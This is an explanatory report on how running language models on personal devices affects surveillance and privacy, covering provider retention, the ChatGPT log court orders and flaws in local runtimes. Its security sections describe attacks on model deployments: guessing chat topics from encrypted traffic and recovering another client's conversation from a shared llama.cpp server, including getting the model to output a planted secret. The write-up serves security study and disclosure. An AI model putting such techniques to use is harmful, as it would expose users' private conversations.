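# Large language models on personal devices: effects on surveillance and data privacy

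## What changes when a language model runs on your own device

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs in a company's data centre while the user's phone or computer sends and receives the text. Smaller models can run on the phone or computer itself. Apple and Google build them into their phone software, Google also delivers one with its Chrome browser, and anyone with a capable laptop can download others for free.

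Running a language model on a personal device improves privacy because people no longer have to hand their messages and files to a company to get help with them. It also creates a privacy risk, because the device now holds software that can summarise, sort and draw conclusions from everything stored there, and people other than the owner might want those conclusions.

A language model stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. *Inference* means running the trained model on new input, either on a provider's servers (*cloud inference*) or on the user's own phone or computer (*on-device inference*). Either way, the model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. *LM-Meter* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of inference speed on phones, describes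 this cycle. For each new token, the software reads information about the earlier tokens from a growing working memory called the key-value cache, passes the result through the model's layers, picks a token and updates the cache.

A model needs other software to open a mailbox. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *harness* for the code around the model that builds the prompt, calls other software and handles the answer. The *prompt* is everything the model receives for one answer, including the user's words and any files, messages or screen content that the harness adds. A prompt can therefore contain forty messages even if the user typed only four words.

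### One request, two paths

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant to "summarise my unread messages". With cloud inference, the request goes like this:

1. The assistant fetches the unread messages from the phone's storage. Some may have arrived under end-to-end encryption, which lets only sender and recipient read a message, but the phone has already decrypted those. Any other app with permission to read messages could look here too.
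2. The harness copies the messages into a prompt, next to the user's instruction. This is the first new copy.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt for the journey and sends it. The network operator can see that the phone contacted the provider, and roughly how much it sent, but not the words.
4. The provider's server decrypts the prompt, since an ordinary model needs readable text. There is now a second copy, on a machine that the user does not control. Unless the provider has built special protections, its staff could look, and so could an intruder.
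5. The server computes the summary and returns it. The provider may keep both prompt and answer; Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found standard retention periods from 30 days to five years in the policies of September 2025.
6. The phone shows the summary, and the assistant may save it.

The messages in this example came from other people, who had no say in how their messages were handled. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026), a paper on speeding up local models, likewise notes that when an assistant with access to personal files uses a cloud model, every document or email thread in the prompt goes to a third party's server.

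With on-device inference, the assistant still fetches the messages and builds the prompt. The phone then loads the model's parameters from storage into memory and runs the prompt through them to produce the summary, so no provider receives the messages.

Several copies remain on the phone, though. The prompt and the key-value cache sit in memory while the model runs. The summary may stay in a notification, a history or a search index. Some software also stores *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable. Summaries, indexes and embeddings are all *derived data*, which can outlast its source. If a friend deletes a message, the summary may still be there. Backups and crash reports can carry these copies to a server, and malware running under the owner's account may be able to read them on the phone.

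### The memory sum

A model runs at a useful speed only if the parameters it is using fit in the device's working memory, and the space they need is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 or more bits per parameter. Before putting a model on a phone or laptop, they *quantize* it, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits, often 4. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and makes the answers somewhat worse.

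| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |

Real files are a little larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives 55.6 GB for the full version of a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba and 16.8 GB for a "4-bit" version. The smaller version uses closer to 5 bits per parameter, because such formats keep some numbers at higher precision. The key-value cache takes additional space, which grows with prompt length.

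Speed also depends on memory. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all of its parameters for every token, so a laptop that writes 20 tokens a second with a 17 GB model has to read about 340 GB from memory each second. Apple described a way around both limits in June 2026, when it presented its third generation of models. The larger of its two on-device models has 20 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 10 GB, more memory than most phones can spare. Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into memory, depending on the request. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every token, so the software chooses which ones to load when it first processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally.

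### What the models on devices can do

Most built-in models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a limit of roughly 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, for flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola. Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion. Google's model for Android, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026 (McCullough, *Gemma 4*, Google, 2026). The next version, Gemini Nano 4, comes in Fast and Full editions (*Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 9to5Google, 2026). Google's Pixel 11 phones, presented in August, run "the latest Gemini Nano model" (Charlston, *The Pixel 11 series*, 2026). On desktop computers, Chrome tests the graphics processor and then downloads a version of Gemini Nano with about 4 or 2 billion parameters (*Understand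 built-in model management in Chrome*, Google, 2025).

These models are far weaker than the best ones on servers. The Full edition of Gemini Nano 4 builds on Gemma 4 E4B, an openly available Google model. The testing company Artificial Analysis's page *Gemma 4 E4B* gives that model a score of 5 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of hard tests. The leading server models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, according to results that the newsletter The Code reposted. Artificial Analysis does not state which version it used for the small model's score, but the page lists a test that was introduced in version 4.3, so the two scores are probably comparable.

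The index is a harsh measure for a phone because it covers agentic office work, physics research and software engineering, which are harder than everyday requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) ran a million real chat and reasoning queries through more than 20 local models and found that they could successfully answer 88.7% of them, judged against the best server models of the time. The largest local models had 20 billion active parameters, far too many for most phones, and each query was a single question with no follow-up. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to searching one's own files. On ordinary laptops, a local 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions from a collection of 10,000 passages came within 4 points of GPT-4o mini, a small cloud model from 2024. That baseline is old and only 147 questions had a reference answer to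 score against, so I would read the result as showing only that the local model is good enough for looking things up.

Laptops can run larger models than phones can. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a 17 GB model on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. The model wrote working code, operated other software and located the pelicans in a photograph. Willison judged that it would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier. It was also slow, at 15 to 30 tokens a second, and with its default settings it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. His one-year lag is at the long end of the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI, a research group, found in August 2025 when it compared models that run on a single top gaming graphics card with the best models available. Epoch added that the real lag might be longer, because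 developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

A phone can summarise messages by itself but will struggle with a long task across several apps. Devices therefore use *fallback*, which means sending a request to a server when the local model cannot handle it. Apple, for instance, uses server models for image generation, complex reasoning and multi-step use of tools. A request that falls back sends the user's data to the cloud, however the feature is labelled.

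### Two positions on privacy

Supporters of on-device inference argue that data which never reaches a provider cannot sit in its logs, leak from its servers or be subpoenaed from the company. Wang and colleagues argue that local inference eliminates the exposure that comes from sending health records, financial data and trade secrets across public networks to remote data centres. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare local inference with hardware that shields data during processing, added statistical noise and computation on encrypted data. These alternatives all reduce what a remote server can learn, but the data, or something derived from it, still leaves the device. Keeping data on the device also protects users if a provider later changes its policy. Mireshghallah and Li note that Anthropic, which had promised not to train on consumers' chats without their explicit agreement, switched in September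 2025 to training on them unless the user objects.

Running a language model on a personal device does not determine who gives it instructions or who receives its output. Surveillance, the systematic watching of people by someone with power over them or an interest in them, has always been limited by how much material people could read. A jealous partner or a suspicious employer who copied ten years of somebody's messages still had to read them. A language model can sort them by topic or find every mention of a doctor. Cloud models can do that too, but a cloud provider charges for the work, may keep a record of it and can refuse. A local model does it for the price of the electricity, with no outside company in a position to notice. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the model works on the device, where messages are already decrypted.

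The evidence for this second position is thinner. Mireshghallah and Li come closest to it, arguing that researchers worry too much about models reciting their training data and too little about models that infer a person's age or location from harmless-looking text, or gather scattered facts about someone. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. But that was a cloud model with access to the web, so the example doesn't establish that a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone can do comparable damage. There is also little research on these risks. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 that they surveyed, 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats, and less than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation and leaks through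 AI agents combined.

Phones ran software over private text before they had language models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 320 machine-learning model files on an iPhone system that the researchers used for testing, including models that sort mail and filter text messages. Each of those does one fixed job, whereas a language model takes any instruction in plain words. Whoever controls the harness can therefore change the instruction from "summarise" to "report" without training a new model.

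I think the two sides are mostly concerned with different adversaries. The first position is very hard to answer when the adversary is the provider, or anyone who would go through the provider, as long as no requests fall back to the provider's servers. But running the model locally offers little protection against a person who holds the unlocked phone or administers it. That person could always have read the messages one by one, but a local model makes the search faster, and derived data gives them more to find.

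### Who might gain access

Eight kinds of people and organisations matter here, and moving inference onto the device changes the position of each in its own way.

| Party | Under cloud inference | Under on-device inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Receives every prompt and answer | Receives nothing, unless the software falls back or reports back |
| Operating-system vendor | Controls the software that handles the messages | Also decides, with each update, which built-in model runs and on what |
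| App makers | See what the user permits, and pay for each request to a model | Can analyse the same data at no charge per request and send home only the conclusions |
| Other users of the device | Can open the chat history | Can open saved summaries and search indexes |
| Employers | Can often get records of work accounts from the provider | Can install and configure software on work devices |
| Police | Can demand records from the provider | Need the device itself or a backup of it |
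| Thieves | Steal a password or break into the provider | Steal the device or get malware onto it |
| Bystanders' adversaries | Depend on a provider that may refuse or keep a record | Can work unobserved on any data they hold |

The bystander in the last row is someone who appears in the data without using the device, such as a friend whose message is waiting to be summarised. Her adversary might be a former partner in the same group chat who wants to find out where she lives now, and no setting on her own phone can prevent that person from doing so.

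### Secrecy and contextual integrity

In her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that a practice violates privacy when it breaks the norms for information in a particular setting, such as a clinic, a friendship or a workplace. Some of these norms cover what it is appropriate to reveal there, and others cover who may pass it on, to whom and on what terms. For example, patients tell doctors things they would hide from an employer, and a doctor who tells the employer violates the patient's privacy. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy, so it is not enough to ask whether anyone new has learned something.

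The two tests can give different results for the same device. Suppose a phone locally summarises a friend's message about her illness and shows the summary on the lock screen, where a colleague reads it. No company has learned anything, but news shared between friends has reached a workplace. Software on a work laptop might also classify private messages and send the employer a single word, "job-hunting", which is hardly any data but reaches the wrong person. Conversely, a patient who uploads a scan to her hospital's server has given up some secrecy but lost no privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

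Her test is weaker for new technology because the norms may not exist yet. People have no settled view on whether a phone may summarise a friend's message the moment it arrives. Nissenbaum favoured established norms by default, but allowed that a new practice could be justified if it served the purposes of the setting better. This leaves much open to dispute, but it draws attention to who receives the information and on what terms, which discussions of "on-device" processing tend to leave out.

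Three questions therefore apply to every case, from chatbot logs to spyware: who loses access to the data, who gains it, and how strong the evidence is. The evidence may be a vendor's account of its own design, a laboratory demonstration or a documented case of harm, and these differ greatly in strength.

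## Chatbot records held by cloud providers

The largest privacy gain from on-device inference is that the provider has no record of the conversation. The size of that gain depends on what records cloud providers keep and who else has obtained them.

### What the providers keep

A provider may keep a chat so the user can find it again, to train its next model, or to investigate abuse. Each purpose has its own retention period, so a chat that disappears from the user's history can still be stored for another purpose. The table gives the consumer terms that Mireshghallah and Li collected in September 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so some of the periods may have changed since.

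| Provider | Ordinary chats | Exceptions | Training on consumer chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | No fixed limit where "legal or security reasons" apply | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training | 2 years for flagged chats, 7 years for their safety scores, 10 years for chats with feedback | Yes, unless the user opts out |
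| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Yes for free users, with history switched on by default for adults |

Users can trigger some of the exceptions without noticing. Rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Once Google's reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google detaches it from the user's account and keeps it even if the user deletes their Gemini history. ChatGPT's Temporary Chats don't appear in the user's history, but they stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. Staff at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, can still see "private" conversations for moderation.

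Business customers get more control over how long OpenAI keeps their data. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), companies with ChatGPT Enterprise set their own retention periods, and some customers of its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests) have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers.

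### The court fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases from publishers and authors before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to look for answers that reproduced their work. Logs of unrelated chats were also relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

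The first dispute was about deletion. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. So on 13 May her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers. It did not affect Enterprise customers, or customers with zero-retention agreements, whose chats OpenAI did not store.

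The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which the judge approved in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside, including deleted chats, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had named, wherever those users were. The company said in October that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time".

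The second dispute was over different conversations. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion logs. They later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business and API customers. It also excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it did not include the chats that the May order had kept from deletion. Accounts that treat the two disputes as one make the case sound worse than it was.

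The parties agreed on the size of the sample but disagreed over how much of it the publishers would see. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations connected to the plaintiffs' works. Its December 2025 brief cited an estimate from the publishers and their expert that such conversations made up 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, 2025). In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 chats. Judge Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and in December extended the order to the authors who were also suing.

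Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards he found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. He also held that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeals ruling about wiretap recordings, but Stein distinguished that case because wiretaps record people secretly, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

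Removing identifying details is probably the weakest of the three safeguards. OpenAI explained in its brief that the process strips out names, contact information and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove private facts that do not identify anyone by themselves, such as an account of someone's finances or immigration status. A few such facts together can identify a person. OpenAI had an obvious interest in stressing this limitation, and its public case page, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, describes the process more favorably, as meant to mask identifying details "and other private information". The same page describes access controls that are supposed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

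OpenAI complied with the order, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that these were anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light. The judge left the privacy arrangements to a confidential conference. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI hid and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they say the company concealed for two years that it had tools to search the logs. OpenAI had told them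 in 2024 that the logs were not readily searchable. If the allegation is right, a narrower search might have been possible much earlier.

By then both sides were using the logs as evidence. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and those requests were still pending on 11 November. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026), which summarises the company's October filing, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. Microsoft had also handed over 8.2 million conversations from its Copilot chatbot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that an expert for the publishers found 59,545 logs, or 0.7%, that shared at least 16 words with news content used to ground Copilot's answers. Microsoft points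 out that the selection favoured chats that mentioned the publishers' websites.

These counts became public through the defendants' briefs, and the two measures are not comparable. They support OpenAI's claim that almost none of the 20 million chats contained the publishers' text. But OpenAI itself now claims that copying is rare, and that claim depends on having the whole sample as its denominator. If the publishers had received only OpenAI's search results, they would have had to take the company's word for the count.

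Either way, opposing lawyers and experts gained access to conversations written by people who were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. The court orders are unusually good evidence of this disclosure, but there is no public report of anyone identifying a user from the sample.

### Public links, an open database and a warrant

In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had created public links and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, though many apparently had not understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option soon afterwards. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of over 370,000 conversations exposed through Grok's public links.

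Poor security at a provider can also expose chatbot records. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, some of which included users' chat histories. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had found it first.

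Mireshghallah and Li also mention more than 225,000 OpenAI logins for sale on criminal markets. The security firm Group-IB, which counted the logins, traced them to malware that had stolen saved passwords from users' own computers, not to a breach of OpenAI. Local inference would not have protected those people, since such malware can usually read chats saved on the computer too.

Police have begun to ask for prompts as well. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover investigator had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child-abuse site, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared two innocuous prompts with their answers. Investigators then asked OpenAI for details of the account that had entered the prompts and for its other conversations. The case shows that police can ask for such records, but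 it provides little evidence of how much the records help them, because investigators seem to have identified the man by other means.

OpenAI figures cited by Forbes suggest that such requests were rare at first. Governments made 71 requests in the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI gave them information from 132 accounts. These figures are two years old. They count only government requests, so they would not include the 20 million conversations in the copyright case.

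### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone without access to a cloud provider's servers may still learn what a chat is about from the flow of network traffic. This traffic is a side channel, an indirect signal that a system gives off while it works. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists side channels as one of the two main threats to chatbots and similar applications.

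Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption scrambles the text but barely changes its length, so a long word makes a larger packet than a short one. The gaps between packets also vary, because some tokens take longer to compute or leave the server in batches. An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi can record both the sizes and the gaps. These don't directly reveal the words, but answers on the same topic tend to share phrasing and length, so software can learn the packet sizes and gaps typical of that topic.

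*Whisper Leak* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, tested whether encrypted chatbot traffic reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and took more than 11,000 unrelated questions from Quora for comparison. They put the questions to 28 models from major providers, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to identify the target topic. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic.

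A classifier that scores well on test data can still be useless if the topic it detects is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore simulated that ratio. For many models, they could set the threshold high enough that every flagged conversation was about the target topic, while still finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. An observer with such a tool would miss most of the people asking about the topic but could be fairly confident about the ones it flagged.

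This was a laboratory result, with one topic and single questions, and the researchers had trained their classifiers on traffic from the models they attacked. Real traffic is messier because people change subject and run several programs at once. But a patient observer can collect more training data and watch the same person over many conversations.

The study compared three defences: adding random padding to each piece of the answer, sending tokens in batches, and injecting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it entirely. After the researchers told the companies about the attack, OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to their streamed responses, Mistral introduced a similar measure, and xAI deployed a protection. Running the model on the device removes the signal, unless the request falls back to a server.

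### Demanding the record or searching the device

In the United States, the legal protection of a record depends heavily on whether a company holds it or a person keeps it on their own device. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. It narrowed this "third-party doctrine" in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for long-term phone location records. Lower courts have also protected the contents of email, and police normally get a warrant before asking a provider for the contents of messages. The Supreme Court has not decided how far these rules apply to chatbot logs.

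Federal law lets police with a warrant obtain stored messages from a provider without telling the user, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the user. Private litigants face a lower standard. In the copyright case, the logs had to be relevant to the claims or defences and proportionate to the needs of the case, but no user had to be suspected of wrongdoing.

Searching a phone is harder for police than getting records from a cloud provider. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The warrant requirement has exceptions for emergencies, for owners who consent and, in many cases, for searches at the border. The owner usually knows that police have taken the phone, and can hire a lawyer. Police may also be unable to unlock it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being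 forced to testify against themselves, but courts disagree about whether it protects suspects from having to reveal a passcode. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to compel a suspect to disclose one in 2019, while New Jersey's allowed compelled disclosure in 2020.

European law protects both kinds of record, and the difference between their protections is smaller. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as legal claims. In a 2024 case from the Austrian district of Landeck, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority to search a phone, except in urgent cases, but it did not limit such searches to serious crime. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data,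 normally within ten days. These rules make providers' records quicker to obtain but do not change the rules for seized phones.

Moving the model onto the device makes it much harder to collect conversations in bulk for a court case. One order to OpenAI yielded 20 million conversations. If those users had run models on their own laptops, the publishers would have had no realistic way to search all of their devices.

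Someone who is under suspicion herself gains less from running a model locally. Police with a warrant and a working passcode can read the chats she saved, along with messages, photos and documents that she might never have pasted into a cloud chatbot. Software that keeps a searchable history of the screen would give them still more. She may be worse off than with a cloud service if the local program saves every chat by default and she had been deleting hers online. In a civil case, too, a party may have to preserve and produce relevant files from her own laptop, and deleting them at that point can bring penalties.

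The strongest privacy claims for local models go too far. Olejnik writes in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that no third party can access the user's data with a local model. This is true of the provider, but a police laboratory may still be able to get the data from the device. He argues more convincingly that users can't easily verify what a provider does with their prompts.

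### Keeping no records

Providers could remove much of the difference by not keeping records. The copyright case supports this, because the 2025 order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements. Deleting chats quickly is weaker protection, since a court can suspend the deletion, as Judge Wang did. Keeping no records would also require providers to give up valuable uses of them, such as training and investigating abuse.

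Zero retention leaves some exposure even when the provider honours it. The operator could still see a prompt while the server computes the answer, unless the server is built to prevent this, and a network observer can still study the traffic. Users also have to trust the company's account of its own systems, whereas they can test a local program by disconnecting the laptop from the internet and seeing whether it still works.

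OpenAI offers zero retention to business customers of its API but not to ordinary ChatGPT users, so most people cannot get it. They can delete a chat, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days, but that limit did not apply to new deletions for four and a half months in 2025.

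## Language models run with Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp

People who want to keep chatbot companies out of their conversations can run a model themselves. They download an *open-weight* model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters, and a free program to run it. Three popular programs are llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. llama.cpp loads the model file, converts the prompt into tokens and generates the answer. Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp. Ollama adds simple commands for downloading and running models, while LM Studio is a desktop app for browsing models, chatting and attaching documents. All three can also work as a *server*, which accepts prompts from other programs on the same computer or, if the owner allows it, from other computers.

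With these programs the owner chooses the model, and no provider takes part in the conversation unless the user picks one of the cloud models that Ollama also offers. When the model runs locally, no company's retention policy applies to the chat, no court can order a company to hand it over, and no encrypted answers cross the network for an observer to analyse.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether prompts stay on the computer. They ran Ollama 205 times in an isolated network environment and found no attempts to connect to the outside. A similar test of LM Studio found no prompts leaving the computer. Both programs go online to download models and updates, so an internet provider may be able to tell that someone uses them, but it can't tell what the person asks.

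Most of the study concerns what happens to the prompt on the computer itself, and those results are much less reassuring.

### Four boundaries and a planted identifier

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that "local" describes where the computation happens but not what the surrounding software does with the prompt. They therefore identified four boundaries in the software and tested each against an attacker who could plausibly reach it but does not control the operating system.

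| Boundary | What should hold | Assumed attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | A malformed model file cannot take over the program | Someone who supplies the model file |
| Lifetime | Prompts do not stay readable in memory after the answer | A program running under the owner's account |
| Persistence | The software does not write prompts to disk unintentionally | A program running under the owner's account |
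| Isolation | One client of a server cannot learn what another client asked | A client with a valid key to the same server |

To trace the prompts, the researchers put a new random identifier in each one. They first checked that the identifier did not already appear where they planned to search, such as the server's memory or LM Studio's files, and searched there again after the model had answered. The identifiers were long enough that a chance match was practically impossible, so any hit showed that text from that request had survived.

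The tests used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft, on an Ubuntu Linux computer with 16 GB of memory. This is ordinary hardware for running models locally, but the results apply to the specific versions tested.

In tests of the integrity boundary, an automated tool fed llama.cpp more than 12 million variations of model files over 24 hours. None crashed the program or caused it to load a malformed model. The program also rejected every malformed file the researchers built by hand. This matters because people download model files from strangers, and a file that could take over the program would make every other protection irrelevant. But 12 million tests cover a small part of what a file can contain, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite two memory flaws that others reported in llama.cpp's code in 2026.

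### Copies left in memory

In every test, llama.cpp's server failed to clear the prompt from its memory, leaving 13 or 14 readable copies after each request.

These copies result from ordinary programming. The server copies the prompt when it reads the request, again when it converts the prompt to the model's input format, and again whenever text outgrows its block of memory. It then releases the old blocks for reuse without erasing them, so the text stays readable until something else overwrites it.

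Copies of prompts accumulate in memory when a server runs for a long time. The researchers sent prompts from 12 simulated users, one after another, and then searched the memory once. They recovered 110 copies of prompts from 11 of the users.

The researchers then modified the software to wipe some of this memory. The number of copies fell to 78 and the volume of recovered text fell by 69%, from about 10.8 MB to 3.4 MB, but they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users. The number of users whose prompts were recovered is the better measure of privacy here, because a single surviving copy is enough to expose a prompt. Wiping seems to have little effect on speed, since clearing the key-value cache changed average response times by less than 0.6%, but finding every copy is hard.

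Using a graphics card doesn't keep text out of main memory, because the main processor still handles it. With part of a model running on the card, the researchers found nine identifiers in main memory after one request, and the same nine after ten idle seconds. After two more requests, they found all sixteen they had planted by then. After shutting down the server, they found none in the memory areas they examined, but they did not establish whether the computer had physically overwritten the data.

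An attacker first needs a way to read that memory. Ibrahim and colleagues assume the attacker has a *same-user program*, meaning any program, including malware, that runs under the owner's account with ordinary permissions. On Windows, such a program can usually read the memory of other programs the same person started. Ubuntu's default settings prevent this unless the program doing the reading started the other one or has administrator rights, so the attack is harder there than the study's description of the attacker suggests.

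A program running under the owner's account can normally open her documents and saved chats, which is far easier than searching memory. If she is the laptop's only user, text left in memory therefore adds little to what malware could already take, except for conversations she deliberately didn't save. Closing the program afterwards removes most of that risk, but some text may already have reached the disk. Murtuza (2026) points out in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* that the swap file, which the operating system uses when memory runs short, can contain prompts that no program saved.

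### Several people on one server

A small company or a family may install a model on one powerful computer and let everyone connect to it. Isolation between users then becomes important, and Ibrahim and colleagues found two ways to bypass it in llama.cpp's server.

The more serious problem involves saved conversations. The server can optionally save the state of a conversation to disk so that a client can continue it later. Before restoring a conversation, the server checks that the client has a valid key, but not that the conversation belongs to that client. In all 200 trials, a second client with its own key could restore the first client's conversation.

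The researchers also prompted each model to continue the restored conversation, to test whether it would output the secret identifier. This happened in 126 of the 200 trials. Google's and Alibaba's models output it every time, Nvidia's half the time and Microsoft's once in 50 trials. The low figure for Microsoft's model is not very reassuring, because the second client had already loaded the conversation and could try other questions.

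The other leak comes from reuse of the key-value cache, which lets the server start answering sooner when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. With Google's model, the average wait for the first token was 0.3 seconds when the beginning was in the cache and 3 seconds when it wasn't. With each of the four models, every cached request was faster than every uncached one, so the researchers could tell the two groups apart perfectly. They could also do this from a home internet connection to a distant server. In simulations, the separation stayed perfect with moderate random network delays and became less reliable with severe ones.

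The delay shows only whether someone has already sent a prompt that begins with particular text. An attacker therefore has to guess that text correctly, which is plausible for a standard form with a patient's name near the top but much less so for a private letter.

Neither leak affects someone whose server has no other clients. But an office that moves its staff from ChatGPT to a shared local server may keep their conversations from OpenAI while exposing them to colleagues. This is arguably worse for an employee who has asked about symptoms or a new job, because a colleague knows who she is and has more reason to care.

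Ibrahim and colleagues write that they reported the flaws to the developers but mention no reply, so it is unclear whether the developers accept the findings or plan to fix the flaws. The developers could object that they never promised llama.cpp would isolate clients from one another, since its security policy makes whoever runs the server responsible for that. That is reasonable for a tool aimed at programmers, but an office manager who has given each employee a separate key would probably assume that the keys keep their chats separate.

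### Servers open to the internet

Some people who run Ollama unintentionally let strangers use it. A normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways people lose this protection. Some install Ollama through Docker, a system for running packaged software, and the standard instructions open it to the computer's whole network. Others follow a tutorial and change a setting to reach the model from another device. Ollama does not ask for a password, so if the computer also has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone can use the model. Most home routers block incoming connections, which protects many people who have made this mistake.

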